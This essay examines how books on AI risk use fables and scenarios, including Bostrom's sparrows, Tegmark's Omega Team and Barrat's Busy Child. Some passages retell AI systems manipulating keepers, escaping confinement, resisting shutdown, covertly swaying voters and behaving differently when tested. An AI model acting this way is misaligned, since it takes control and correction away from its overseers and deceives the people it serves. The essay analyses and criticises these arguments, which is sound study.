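# Fables, fictional prologues and parables as persuasion in books about AI risk

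## Why do books about AI risk tell stories?

Since 2014, several books for general readers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and do irreparable harm. Four of the best known are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All four contain premises and replies to objections, but they also contain fiction. Bostrom tells a fable about sparrows, Tegmark opens with a science fiction story, and Russell asks readers to imagine a message from aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares begin chapters with parables and later follow a fictional AI called Sable from its creation to human extinction.

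All four books use two terms. *Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, which is harder than it sounds. In a 2019 episode of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell gave the example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks for the airport. Under the usual way of designing such systems, reaching the airport becomes the car's sole purpose. A human driver would understand that the passenger might want to turn round if a hospital rang about an injured child. Russell added that alignment cannot mean copying human values into a machine, since people do not fully know their own preferences. He had never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he did not know whether he would like it.

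### The four books

Bostrom is a philosopher, and Oxford University Press published his book. He argues that superintelligence would probably follow quickly once machines reach roughly human ability. He also argues that almost any final goal would give a superintelligent machine reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, so its makers would have to work out how to control it before the first one existed. The book was widely read outside philosophy departments, although some newspaper reviewers found it difficult.

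Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote for a wider public. He explained his title in Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0* podcast interview: bacteria, which learn nothing in their lifetimes, are Life 1.0; humans, who can learn, are Life 2.0; and Life 3.0 could also redesign its own hardware. He mainly argues that intelligence brings power, for good or ill depending on the goals behind it, and that people well outside AI research should be deciding now what future they want.

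Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's leading textbook. He says in his preface that the book is for a general audience, though he hopes specialists will also rethink their assumptions. He attacks the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, which would give them reason to ask permission and to let people switch them off.

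The most recent and starkest book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published for general readers in September 2025. They argue that current training methods do not let developers choose a superintelligence's goals, and that such a system would take the resources people need to live, so everyone would die. They call for a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI.

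### A danger without a precedent

Writers warning about superintelligence have no past disaster to describe, as a writer warning about floods does. Nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligence, and the authors think that one such loss might be the last. Tegmark contrasts this with older inventions such as fire, which people discovered and had accidents with before they invented the fire extinguisher. He thinks learning from mistakes is "a ridiculous strategy" when the technology is powerful enough.

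Close precedents are scarce too. Russell found a few cases in which one party tries to get another to act on its behalf. Economists study how employers can get employees who would rather be at home to do their jobs, and ecologists study species that live in partnership. But he could think of no case in which the party supposedly in control was the less intelligent one.

The gap is not total, however. Russell himself points to social media, where companies set algorithms to maximise clicks. By his account, the algorithms did so partly by shifting users' tastes toward extremes, because people with extreme tastes click more predictably. If he is right, this is a real example of a system pursuing the wrong objective with bad results, but it is still far from human extinction. To argue from one to the other, an author needs theory, a comparison with something distant, or an invented case, and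 the invented case is much the easiest to read.

### Fable, parable, analogy and scenario

These books use different kinds of invented stories. A *fable* is a short invented tale, often with animals, that stands for a general claim. In Bostrom's fable, sparrows set out to find an owl to serve them before anyone has worked out how to tame it. A *parable* is a short invented tale that makes one point about a different, real case. Russell wrote a very short one as an exchange of emails, in which aliens announce that they will arrive in thirty to fifty years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

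An *analogy* carries a conclusion from a familiar case, the *source*, to an unfamiliar one, the *target*. Russell says, for example, that humans have pursued their own objectives at the expense of gorillas, and that it would be foolish to build machines that could treat humans the same way. Gorillas are the source and AI is the target. A *scenario* is a longer fictional account of how events could unfold in a world like ours. In Tegmark's tale, for instance, the Omega Team secretly builds an AI and uses it to take over the world.

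These devices overlap, since most fables and parables contain an analogy. The labels are still useful because a critic has to challenge each device differently. Someone who doubts an analogy looks for a relevant difference between the two things compared. Russell points out one in his own analogy when he notes that people have some say over AI but would have none over aliens. Someone who doubts a scenario would naturally object that events would not go that way, an objection nobody would make to the fable of the sparrows.

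### Wiener and Barrat

Before Bostrom, Norbert Wiener used several old tales to much the same end in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was the mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He worried partly that a machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only when it is too late to intervene. He illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the counter-spell, Wiener observed, he might have drowned before finding it. Wiener also described a factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

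Wiener also drew a warning from stories about wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and soon learns that his son has been killed by machinery at work. The son's employer offers the family £200 in compensation. Wiener thought such tales assume that magic is literal-minded, and he thought machines were literal-minded too. He warned that anyone who starts a machine that cannot easily be stopped had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

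The argument in Wiener's article does not depend on the tales. He has already discussed programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers, and his bottle factory example illustrates the same danger as the sorcerer's apprentice without any magic. The genie of the *Arabian Nights* even fits the argument badly, because Wiener lists it among the literal-minded agencies, yet in his own summary it has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees it. Malice is a different danger from obeying an instruction too exactly, so a reader who remembered only the genie would misunderstand what Wiener feared.

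The other forerunner, Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), came out a year before Bostrom's book. Its first chapter opens with a scenario in which an AI that its makers call the Busy Child is rewriting its own program. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 percent more intelligent. The makers have disconnected it from the internet as a precaution. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human and wants to escape.

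Barrat's arithmetic works. Gains of 3 percent, compounded, reach a factor of a thousand after about 234 rewrites, or one roughly every twelve minutes for two days. But the reader has to grant that every rewrite yields another 3 percent, however clever the machine already is. Barrat simply stipulates this, and readers can easily let it pass in a story.

Barrat then asks readers to imagine waking in a prison guarded by mice and to consider what they might offer the guards for their freedom, such as a recipe for a superb cheese torte, perhaps, or protection from whatever the cats are building. He knows this is risky. A few paragraphs later he warns against treating a machine as if it had human motives, and concedes that imagining it as a bargaining partner has already put people at a disadvantage. He writes that "we have no experience" of dealing with anything superintelligent. So he uses the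 reader's sympathy with a captive to explain something that, by his own account, would not have a humanlike mind. I suspect this difficulty is unavoidable for anybody who writes a scenario with an AI as its main character.

Later authors told similar stories. Barrat points out that farmers plough up the dens of field mice without hating mice. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark makes the same point with an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric scheme. He also retells the myth of King Midas, whose wish for gold went wrong as wishes on the monkey's paw do.

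### The authors' own reasons

Tegmark has been the most direct about what his story was for. He told Ask A Biologist's interviewer that people are "so hung up about robots", when motors and hinges are old technology and intelligence is what matters. He wanted readers to see how much power an AI could gain without a body. He wrote the story first and meant it for chapter four, until his editor suggested opening the book with it. He left out the ending so that readers would ask themselves how the story might end and whether they would want it to happen, and he asks them these questions directly in the last paragraph of the prelude. Bostrom also withheld his ending. He called the fable unfinished and dedicated the book to the one sparrow who had urged the others to think about taming first.

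Russell came up with his comparison with aliens for a talk that had to be completely nontechnical. He recalls in *Human Compatible* that he gave it in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people without scientific training. He asked them to imagine how the world would react to notice that aliens would land in a few decades, and then to compare that with its reaction to the prospect of superintelligent AI. He had already taken the question behind the book from fiction. In David Lodge's novel *Small World*, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and they have no answer ready. Russell thought that AI researchers, who had spent decades trying to build machines as intelligent as people, should face a similar question: what if you succeed? In his review of *Human Compatible*,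 Gilbey (2019) noticed how often Russell refers to science fiction, from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops".

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their long scenario on the book's companion site, in *Why did you pick this setup?*. They use it to tie together the abstract arguments of the book's first part, not as a forecast, and they say that some people find the danger more real once they have vividly imagined one path to ruin. They set the story close to the present because that was easier to write, and they think a truly realistic story would strike readers as less plausible, much as an account of social media would have baffled most people in 1925. They also grant that every added detail is another chance to be wrong. Barrat's chapter contains a small error of this kind. He imagines microscopic machines that copy themselves every minute and a half and puts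 their number at more than 68 billion after ten hours, but if they doubled at that rate they would pass that number within the first hour.

This defence rests on two claims that need different support. The first, that a vivid story makes danger feel real, is about readers' psychology and could be true even if the danger did not exist. The second, that nearly all paths lead to the same end, is about the world, and one story cannot establish it. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accept this. They write that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, and they rely mainly on the arguments of Part I. They also invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and predict that it will depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The challenge is fair, but their judgment of what is unrealistic comes from the same arguments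 that those readers have not accepted.

Readers of their book have disagreed about whether the stories help. Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* quotes an endorsement from the actor Stephen Fry, who thought the book's analogies and parables explained the subject to general readers better than any other book he had read. Transformer's *Book Review* found the parables often effective but needlessly self-referential. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objected that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but that this one relies instead on vague theory illustrated by lengthy parables and analogies. These judgments concern how well the stories were made or whether they amounted to proof. Whether the stories persuaded readers, and what false beliefs they gave them, are separate questions.

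## What does Bostrom's fable of the sparrows argue?

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with the fable, which takes up about a page. A flock of sparrows imagines how much easier life would be with an owl to help build nests and protect them. They decide to find an owl egg and raise the chick. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow who worries a lot, objects. He thinks they should learn how to tame an owl before they bring one home. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait, and they fly off. The few who stay behind try to work out how to tame owls. They find this very difficult, especially with no owl to practise on, and they fear that the flock will return with an egg before they have an answer. The story ends before the flock returns.

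In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile, Khatchadourian (2015) mentions an earlier fable about a kingdom terrorised by a dragon, which Bostrom used to make a moral case for ending death by medical means. Yet Bostrom distrusts fiction as a guide to the future because novelists and film-makers pick events that make a good story. When Fitch asked him about the fable and his other literary experiments in an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he replied that his fables come to him intuitively but reflect a view of the world he reached by analysis. If so, the fable of the sparrows should match the book's argument, and it mostly does.

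### The easiest page of a hard book

Few readers found the rest of the book as simple as the fable. Khatchadourian called it dense, though often lucidly argued, and noticed moments of "messianic urgency" in the analytical prose. He thought some passages were too speculative to take seriously, such as a question about what would follow if a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. The example is unfair, because Bostrom was arguing that we would learn almost nothing from such a number. Khatchadourian also found deadpan humour in the book. Bostrom writes that many of its points are probably wrong, and adds in an endnote that he does not know which ones.

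Clive Cookson of the Financial Times thought the language sometimes opaque, and Tom Chivers of the Telegraph found the book hard to read but rewarding. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, was more enthusiastic. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), he judged Bostrom's book clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject, including Barrat's book, but he found the last chapters, on what society should do, rather abstract and short of concrete suggestions.

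Despite the difficulty, the book caused an immediate stir among academics and, more surprisingly, became a New York Times bestseller, according to the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016). Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits it, more than any other book, with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". It is unclear how much the sparrows contributed, but Terence Eden, reviewing the book on his blog in 2026, wrote that the fable should be "the end of the discussion". That is a lot to expect of one page, since most of the reasons for believing the fable are in the chapters that follow.

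### Owl, egg and taming

The owl stands for superintelligence. Bostrom needed a creature that could be very useful to the sparrows but that they could not overpower. Readers of the fable already know that an owl is stronger than a sparrow, but in the rest of the book Bostrom has to argue that a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over people. In Brundage's summary, he argues that digital minds would have enormous advantages over biological ones because people could copy them, edit them and give them more memory and processing power. Bostrom also follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

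The egg is an AI at an early stage, when it is still harmless. What matters is how fast it grows. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort going into improving it, which he calls optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

At some point, an AI system may begin to do most of the work of improving itself. If that work increases in proportion to the system's intelligence, and improvement stays equally difficult, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom does not rule out a slow rise, but he takes seriously a *fast takeoff*, a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

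The fable doesn't suggest this idea, since owlets grow at a steady and familiar pace. Critics have also disputed the idea. Brundage cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress. He also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who thought machines might hit a kind of wall because of growing complexity. Bengio suggested the same wall might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

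Scronkfinkle wants the flock to learn how to tame an owl before bringing one home, which closely matches the book's argument. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom worries it will take longer to learn to control a superintelligence than to build one. If he is right, even a flock that started both jobs on the same day would have its owl too soon. Brundage complained that many newspaper writers missed this point and tried to debunk the worry by listing what current AI could not do. Those limits don't answer Bostrom's worry, just as the flock's failure to find an egg so far wouldn't answer Scronkfinkle's.

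The sparrows who stay behind resemble the researchers Bostrom hoped to recruit. He told Fitch that one aim of the book was to break the control problem into smaller problems that academics could work on, because people can believe superintelligence is risky without knowing what to do next. Researchers had little to experiment on at the time. A year after the book came out, Khatchadourian wrote that AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors.

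The fable's open ending fits the book less well, because it is milder than Bostrom's argument. He writes that the results could range from extremely good to human extinction, but he also argues that catastrophe is the likely outcome unless people take great care.

### What the flock never discusses

The largest gap is that nobody in the fable explains why taming an owl should be hard. Readers accept it because they know that owls are wild, strong and eat small birds. None of this applies to a machine, which has no wild nature. Brundage points out that people design an AI's motives, whereas the sparrows can't choose the nature of the owl that hatches.

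The book fills the gap with two claims. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A mind as capable as Einstein's could, without contradiction, want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The second, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that almost any final goal would lead a machine to protect itself and gather resources. Together they imply that intelligence will not correct a badly chosen goal and may make it much more dangerous. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb everybody in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Someone who rejects either claim could enjoy the fable and still think that taming will be easy.

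The fable also has only one flock, while *Superintelligence* is partly about competition. The critical paper *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) begins its list of Bostrom's propositions with the claim that a system intelligent enough relative to the others gains a "decisive strategic advantage" and determines the fate of the world. On this reading, people, governments, emulated brains and computers all compete. Rivals would make Scronkfinkle's advice much harder to follow, because while one flock stopped to study taming, another might raise an owl, perhaps with less care. Bostrom wants AI projects to collaborate, but Brundage noted that he does not explain how to get competing companies to do so.

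Some critics doubt that any one project could get so far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, thinks intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, using many separate parts. There would then be no single thing to improve, and he could not see how one project would outpace the rest of the world. In the fable's terms, Hanson's future would have many owls, none much bigger than the others. That could still be bad for the sparrows, but it differs from the future Bostrom's fable warns about.

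### Is the owl hungry?

*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reports Bostrom's view that AI could be dangerous without having evil motives, so his fable is not a warning about hostile machines, even though owls eat sparrows. He explained why in his conversation with Fitch, where he complained that people use the word "empathy" both for understanding what others think and feel and for caring about it. Psychopaths are often good at the first and lack the second. Bostrom expects an advanced AI to understand people very well, but to care about them only if its designers succeed in making it care.

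The owl partly fits as an image of dangerous AI, because it kills without malice. But an owl wants to eat sparrows, and a cautious flock could avoid that danger by adopting a bird that doesn't, such as a goose. In Bostrom's argument, people can't avoid the danger so easily, because a machine with no interest in them could still destroy them as a side effect, as happens to the anthill in Tegmark's example.

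Scronkfinkle asks only that the sparrows learn to tame an owl first, so it would also be a misreading to conclude that they should never look for one. Bostrom himself has always wanted superintelligence to be developed. In a 2015 talk at the Royal Society, which Khatchadourian attended, he told AI researchers that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. A member of the audience objected that people might not be able to contain such an AI. Bostrom answered that some people think control is hopeless and others expect it to happen automatically, and that both views imply that nobody needs to make an effort now.

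Bostrom (2026) has since gone much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he considers the harm of waiting, which the fable leaves out. The sparrows want an owl to make their lives easier, not to save them, but about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

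His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, he assumes that their risk of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

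(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. Few people would accept odds like that on behalf of everybody. The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan: if success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to about 33 percent. It also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, whereas the 2014 book ended by giving moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view, to reducing the risk of extinction. He later introduced the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a warning that it leaves out other factors that matter to the overall choice.

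In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That describes only half of Bostrom's advice. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available and then pausing before deploying it fully. He draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence. In the terms of the fable, he now wants to fetch the egg quickly and do much of the taming before letting the owl out.

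### Is there still no owl to practise on?

This change of plan depends on researchers now having capable AI models to study. The sparrows had no owl to study, and this is the most dated detail of the fable. Some problems that Bostrom had only described in theory have begun to appear in these models. He told Gulan Media (2026) that the most advanced models can work out that they may have reason to behave one way in a test and another way in real use. A model that behaves well only when watched would be hard to control, but researchers who have seen this happen know more about the task than Scronkfinkle's followers did.

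Work with real models has also shown how good behaviour can fail to carry over from one task to another. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, about a DeepMind model called Sparrow that he had worked on around 2022. It mostly answered factual questions, and its training had made it fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism but readily wrote horrible racist poems. Developers who see a failure like this can change the data or the training method and try again, which nobody could do in 2014.

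Irving is not very reassured by this. He thinks something important will change when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the evidence so far comes from before that point. He has disagreed about this with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, since they were both at OpenAI, where they sketched the argument on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it was scaled up. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, and he thinks the companies' current methods could work. But he would not rely on them, because a serious enough failure of alignment might be irreversible, whereas a failed attempt to make a model more capable does little harm.

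The objection also comes up among people at the companies who are less worried. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. When Wiblin, another host of the podcast, interviewed him in December 2025, they discussed why success with current models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

Bostrom's 2026 paper falls between the fable and the optimists. Before AGI exists, he writes, researchers can study earlier systems and develop theories, but they do not know exactly which algorithms they will have to make safe. Once they have the real system, he expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months, followed by fairly fast progress for about another year. Progress would then slow as the easier problems ran out. His models therefore often favour a pause that starts after AGI arrives and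 lasts for months or a few years.

The sparrows that flew off to find an egg had a point, because some work on controlling AI may have to wait until there is a system to study. But researchers can benefit from studying the new system only if they can keep it contained while they do so. Bostrom told Fitch that people should not rely on keeping an AI in a box, and that the main task was to make sure it was on their side even if it got out. Studying a system briefly while slowly increasing its abilities relies less on containment, but still requires it. By Scronkfinkle's reasoning, researchers should know how strong the containment is before they build the system.

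### The paperclip machine

Unlike the sparrow fable, Bostrom's other famous illustration gives a reason why control might be hard. He first described it in 2003. In Chen's version, someone gives a machine the harmless goal of getting as many paperclips as possible. The machine begins by collecting them, then improves its own program because it could get more if it were smarter. Eventually it buys paperclips, steals them and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory, though neither the machine nor anyone else in the story wishes anyone harm.

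Paperclips are only an example. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, the goal of making them suits the purpose because nobody is likely to give it to a real AI and because, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, it stirs up no feelings. Bostrom used the example in the same way with Fitch, mentioning endless paperclips alongside "some goal that we'd regard as completely worthless". It illustrates the two claims the fable omits, that a very intelligent machine can have a stupid goal and that pursuing almost any goal without limit uses up things people need.

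Some readers nevertheless took the paperclip example as a forecast. In the forum discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, one contributor argued that nobody will ever build a paperclip maximiser, and that people who rightly dismiss the example may go on to dismiss AI risk as a whole. Another asked whether the objection was only to paperclips or to every goal of that kind, such as collecting stamps. Objecting only that paperclips are unrealistic misses the point, since their being unrealistic is part of why they suit the example. But if the objection is that no developer would release a powerful AI to maximise the quantity of anything, it applies to the argument itself, and changing the example would not answer it.

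*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* blames the usual retelling for a common misconception. In that version, John asks an AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. She takes him literally, empties his bank account, builds factories and kills everyone so that nobody can turn her off. This makes the problem sound like a misunderstanding that a machine with better English would avoid. That is close to what Wiener feared from literal-minded machines, but Bostrom says that an AI with the goal of making people happy may understand perfectly well that its makers meant something else. It would still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Chen's summary blurs this distinction by attributing the danger to an agent that "lacks common sense", so the confusion did not start with careless forum readers.

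Other writers have used the machine to describe the present. According to O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the novelist Charles Stross think the world already has paperclip maximisers in businesses that raise their share prices regardless of the harm to people or the environment. This could be a fair criticism of companies, but it does not show whether a future AI would behave the same way. Bostrom made a general complaint to Fitch that such uses of the future were really criticism of the present, and said he was interested in the future "in its own right".

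## What does Tegmark's story of the Omega Team show?

The prelude to *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) follows the Omega Team over about 19 pages, from the morning they start up their AI until, some years later, they control the world. Unlike Bostrom's sparrows, who never get an owl, the team members already have their AI, and so far it does what they ask.

### From odd jobs to world government

The Omegas work inside a company that sells ordinary AI products, and most of their colleagues see them as harmless dreamers. Their chief executive chose them for idealism as well as talent. They know their plan is dangerous, but they are convinced that if they don't build general AI first, someone less idealistic will. They have made their AI, Prometheus, especially good at programming other AI systems because they accept a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines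 is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

Prometheus starts work at nine on a Friday morning, with a stored copy of much of the web but no connection to the internet. It is slightly worse than the Omegas at programming AI but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself once. By two in the afternoon its fifth version astonishes them, and that night they put the tenth to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay strangers for small jobs such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can handle about half the types of job on offer, and it writes a small program dedicated to each. Every dollar the Omegas spend on computing brings in more than two, and they reinvest the money about every eight hours. These figures are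 consistent with the story's timeline, since at that rate anyone who started with less than $20,000 on Friday night would be making about a million dollars a day by Sunday. The Omegas stop expanding at roughly that level for fear of attracting attention.

The Omegas choose films over computer games as their next product because a security specialist on the team points out that games have to run on buyers' own machines, where the team could not confine whatever Prometheus had written. Films don't carry that risk. On Sunday night the team watches Prometheus's first film, an animated comedy, and some of them are in tears by the end. Their entertainment site earns $10 million a day within a month of opening and over $100 million a day after three months. To explain where so many series come from, they invent film producers in places such as Yakutsk, which few journalists will visit.

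The Omegas next move into technology. Prometheus writes research reports, which the Omegas give to scientists they have hired, pretending that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Soon companies around the world are launching better batteries, cheap solar panels and a promising cancer drug, and nobody outside knows that the companies all have the same owner. Robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport and farming. The Omegas' companies then hire many of the people who lost their jobs to work on community projects that local people consider long overdue.

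The Omegas also open free news channels without advertisements. In bitterly divided countries, they give each faction its own channel. At first they use the channels only to earn trust, mostly through good local reporting. About two years after Prometheus's launch, they begin using them to persuade. Voters warm to seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, free trade and open borders, whose hidden purpose is to weaken every existing centre of power. Prometheus picks the candidates, who win by landslides. A Humanitarian Alliance, supported by the Omegas' companies, provides better schools and services than governments do and gradually becomes a world government. Carefully organised coups or uprisings remove the few dictators who refuse to be bought.

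Tegmark never says what goals Prometheus has. The Omegas use it as an oracle that answers their questions and draws up their plans, even advising them whom to bribe, but they themselves decide to take over the world. They confine it because they can't be sure what its goals will become as it rewrites itself. The Omegas' own goals are also unclear, beyond a general wish to help humanity. At the end, a single power runs the planet, backed by an intelligence that could help life flourish for billions of years, and the narrator asks what exactly the Omegas were planning to do.

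### A takeover without a villain

Much of the story's persuasive force comes from brand names and prices. The Omegas rent computers from Amazon, overtake Netflix, and admit to wasting many hours on the video game *Skyrim*. They give away the first episode of each series and charge 49 cents for the rest. Most of what they do later also resembles what real companies do, such as buying a struggling competitor, donating to politicians or paying for a popular local project, so readers will have trouble finding the moment when somebody should have stopped them.

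The narrator stays close to the team, shares its good humour and reports the bribes in the same tone as the popcorn. When governments censor the news channels, the Omegas comply, under the private slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." The losers are mostly people few readers will pity, such as arms manufacturers and financiers, though ordinary savers also lose part of their pensions. In repeated polls, most voters say life is getting better.

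Tegmark explains this by noting that the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4 percent of the world's income before Prometheus. The Omegas could therefore double those people's incomes for about 4 percent of world income, which would be a cheap way for the owners of most of the economy to win elections. This may be the most disturbing number in the story, and it reflects inequality that existed before the AI.

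The first step in the story is enormous, though it looks as small as the others. Within five hours on the first day, a program that was slightly worse than its makers at designing AI becomes much better at it. Everything later depends on this, yet Tegmark spends only a paragraph on it and many pages on films, patents and elections. By the time the Alliance is running the world, a reader may have forgotten accepting this premise. Barrat's Busy Child, with its steady gains of 3 percent, depends on a similar assumption. Each further step also makes the whole story less probable, however natural that step seems.

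### Chapter 4 lets the AI act for itself

Tegmark returns to the Omegas in chapter 4, beginning with a darker version of their story. According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, the team in this version uses Prometheus to set up a police state under its total control. The same people could do this with the same technology if their goals changed or if the wrong member of the team took charge. In the prelude, the public's only protection is the Omegas' good character, and once the Alliance has replaced national governments, nobody is left who could remove them.

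He then asks why Prometheus would go on obeying. He invites readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except them, and that a group of kindergartners has locked them in a cell and told them to help humanity flourish. Explaining everything to the children through the bars would be hopelessly slow. Tegmark's prisoner has accepted the jailers' goal and has a reason to leave because of it, whereas Barrat's prisoner among the mice just wanted to be free. This makes Tegmark's story the better comparison for an AI that means no harm. In SuperSummary's quotation, the prisoner finds the work "frustratingly inefficient", and a machine may not feel frustration. But the argument holds without that feeling if the machine would achieve more of its goal outside than inside, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts for almost any goal.

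In this version, Prometheus manipulates one of its keepers, escapes and carries out a similar takeover without the Omegas. According to Leonardo Impett's review in New Left Review, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would be bound to escape eventually, in which case the Omegas' world government is only temporary.

The two versions call for different precautions, which can conflict. The Omegas keep Prometheus secret and let very few people near it, which makes sense if the main danger is that the machine escapes or a government steals it. But the same secrecy keeps out everybody who might have objected to their plan, so people worried about tyranny would want many more people watching the project.

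Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias review, *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, quotes a passage in which Tegmark says that these scenarios share two features. One is a fast takeoff, from subhuman to vastly superhuman intelligence in days rather than decades. The other is a "unipolar outcome", in which a single entity controls the Earth. Tegmark calls the likelihood of both "a major controversy" and devotes the rest of the chapter to slower and more competitive futures, and to people who merge with machines or copy their minds into them.

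### Warning, forecast, plan or science fiction

Some readers will have met the story without the rest of the book, because Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017) printed the prelude as an extract. The extract's subheading was "How AI might take over the world", although in the prelude people take over. Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018), which quotes the extract, complained that Tegmark never explains why Prometheus "actually wants anything" or why it would have a plan. In the prelude Prometheus doesn't need a plan, since the Omegas have one. The complaint is more relevant to chapter 4, but Tegmark tries to answer it later in the book. Dan Falk's review in Undark, *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, describes Tegmark's attempt to explain, from thermodynamics and evolution, how a lump of metal can have goals. Falk praised the book without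 mentioning the Omegas.

Hanson took the story as a forecast and disputed it on much the same grounds as Bostrom's argument. This time he objected in particular to the idea that a simple, secret design could make a computer better at thinking in general, and only afterwards at specific tasks. People do not learn that way, since students mostly pick up specific skills and struggle to apply a lesson even to a slightly different exam question a month later. New technologies have also tended to improve gradually, with no team far ahead of the others. The nearest precedent Hanson could think of was the human ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and he says that even with it people took roughly a million years to take over the planet.

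Tegmark says that if one team's AI improved fast enough, no rival could catch up. Hanson accepts this, and his best point is that it tells us very little about whether any team's AI will improve that fast. The prelude has the same weakness, because it describes in detail what could follow from a fast takeoff but gives almost no reason to expect one. Tegmark had said that the matter was controversial, though, and Hanson quotes him saying so. It seems fairer to criticize the prelude for making a disputed premise look routine than for making a prediction.

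Bloodworth (2018), by contrast, found most of the book's projections plausible because Tegmark explains how each might come about, and he thought this made the book as gripping as a novel by Philip K. Dick or Isaac Asimov. He was writing about the book in general, not the Omegas, but his reason applies well to the prelude. It is a weak reason to find a projection plausible, though, because a clear account of how something could happen shows only that it is possible, or at least that the writer has noticed no obstacle. A good novelist can give such an account of events that never come close to happening.

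A few readers thought the Omegas' world sounded rather pleasant. John Wyatt (2020) called the story a "highly positive scenario" and listed its cancer drugs, schools and affordable housing. He mentioned the covert campaigns of persuasion but left out the bribes and the coups. He also wrote that the team launches its AI onto the internet, when in fact the Omegas work hard to keep it off. The error matters because the happy version depends on their belief that they can keep Prometheus confined. Mind Matters also took the result for a utopia, but hated it. In its view, Prometheus makes the world "a bureaucrat’s idea of a vastly better place", where people enjoy films with a message and do as the films tell them.

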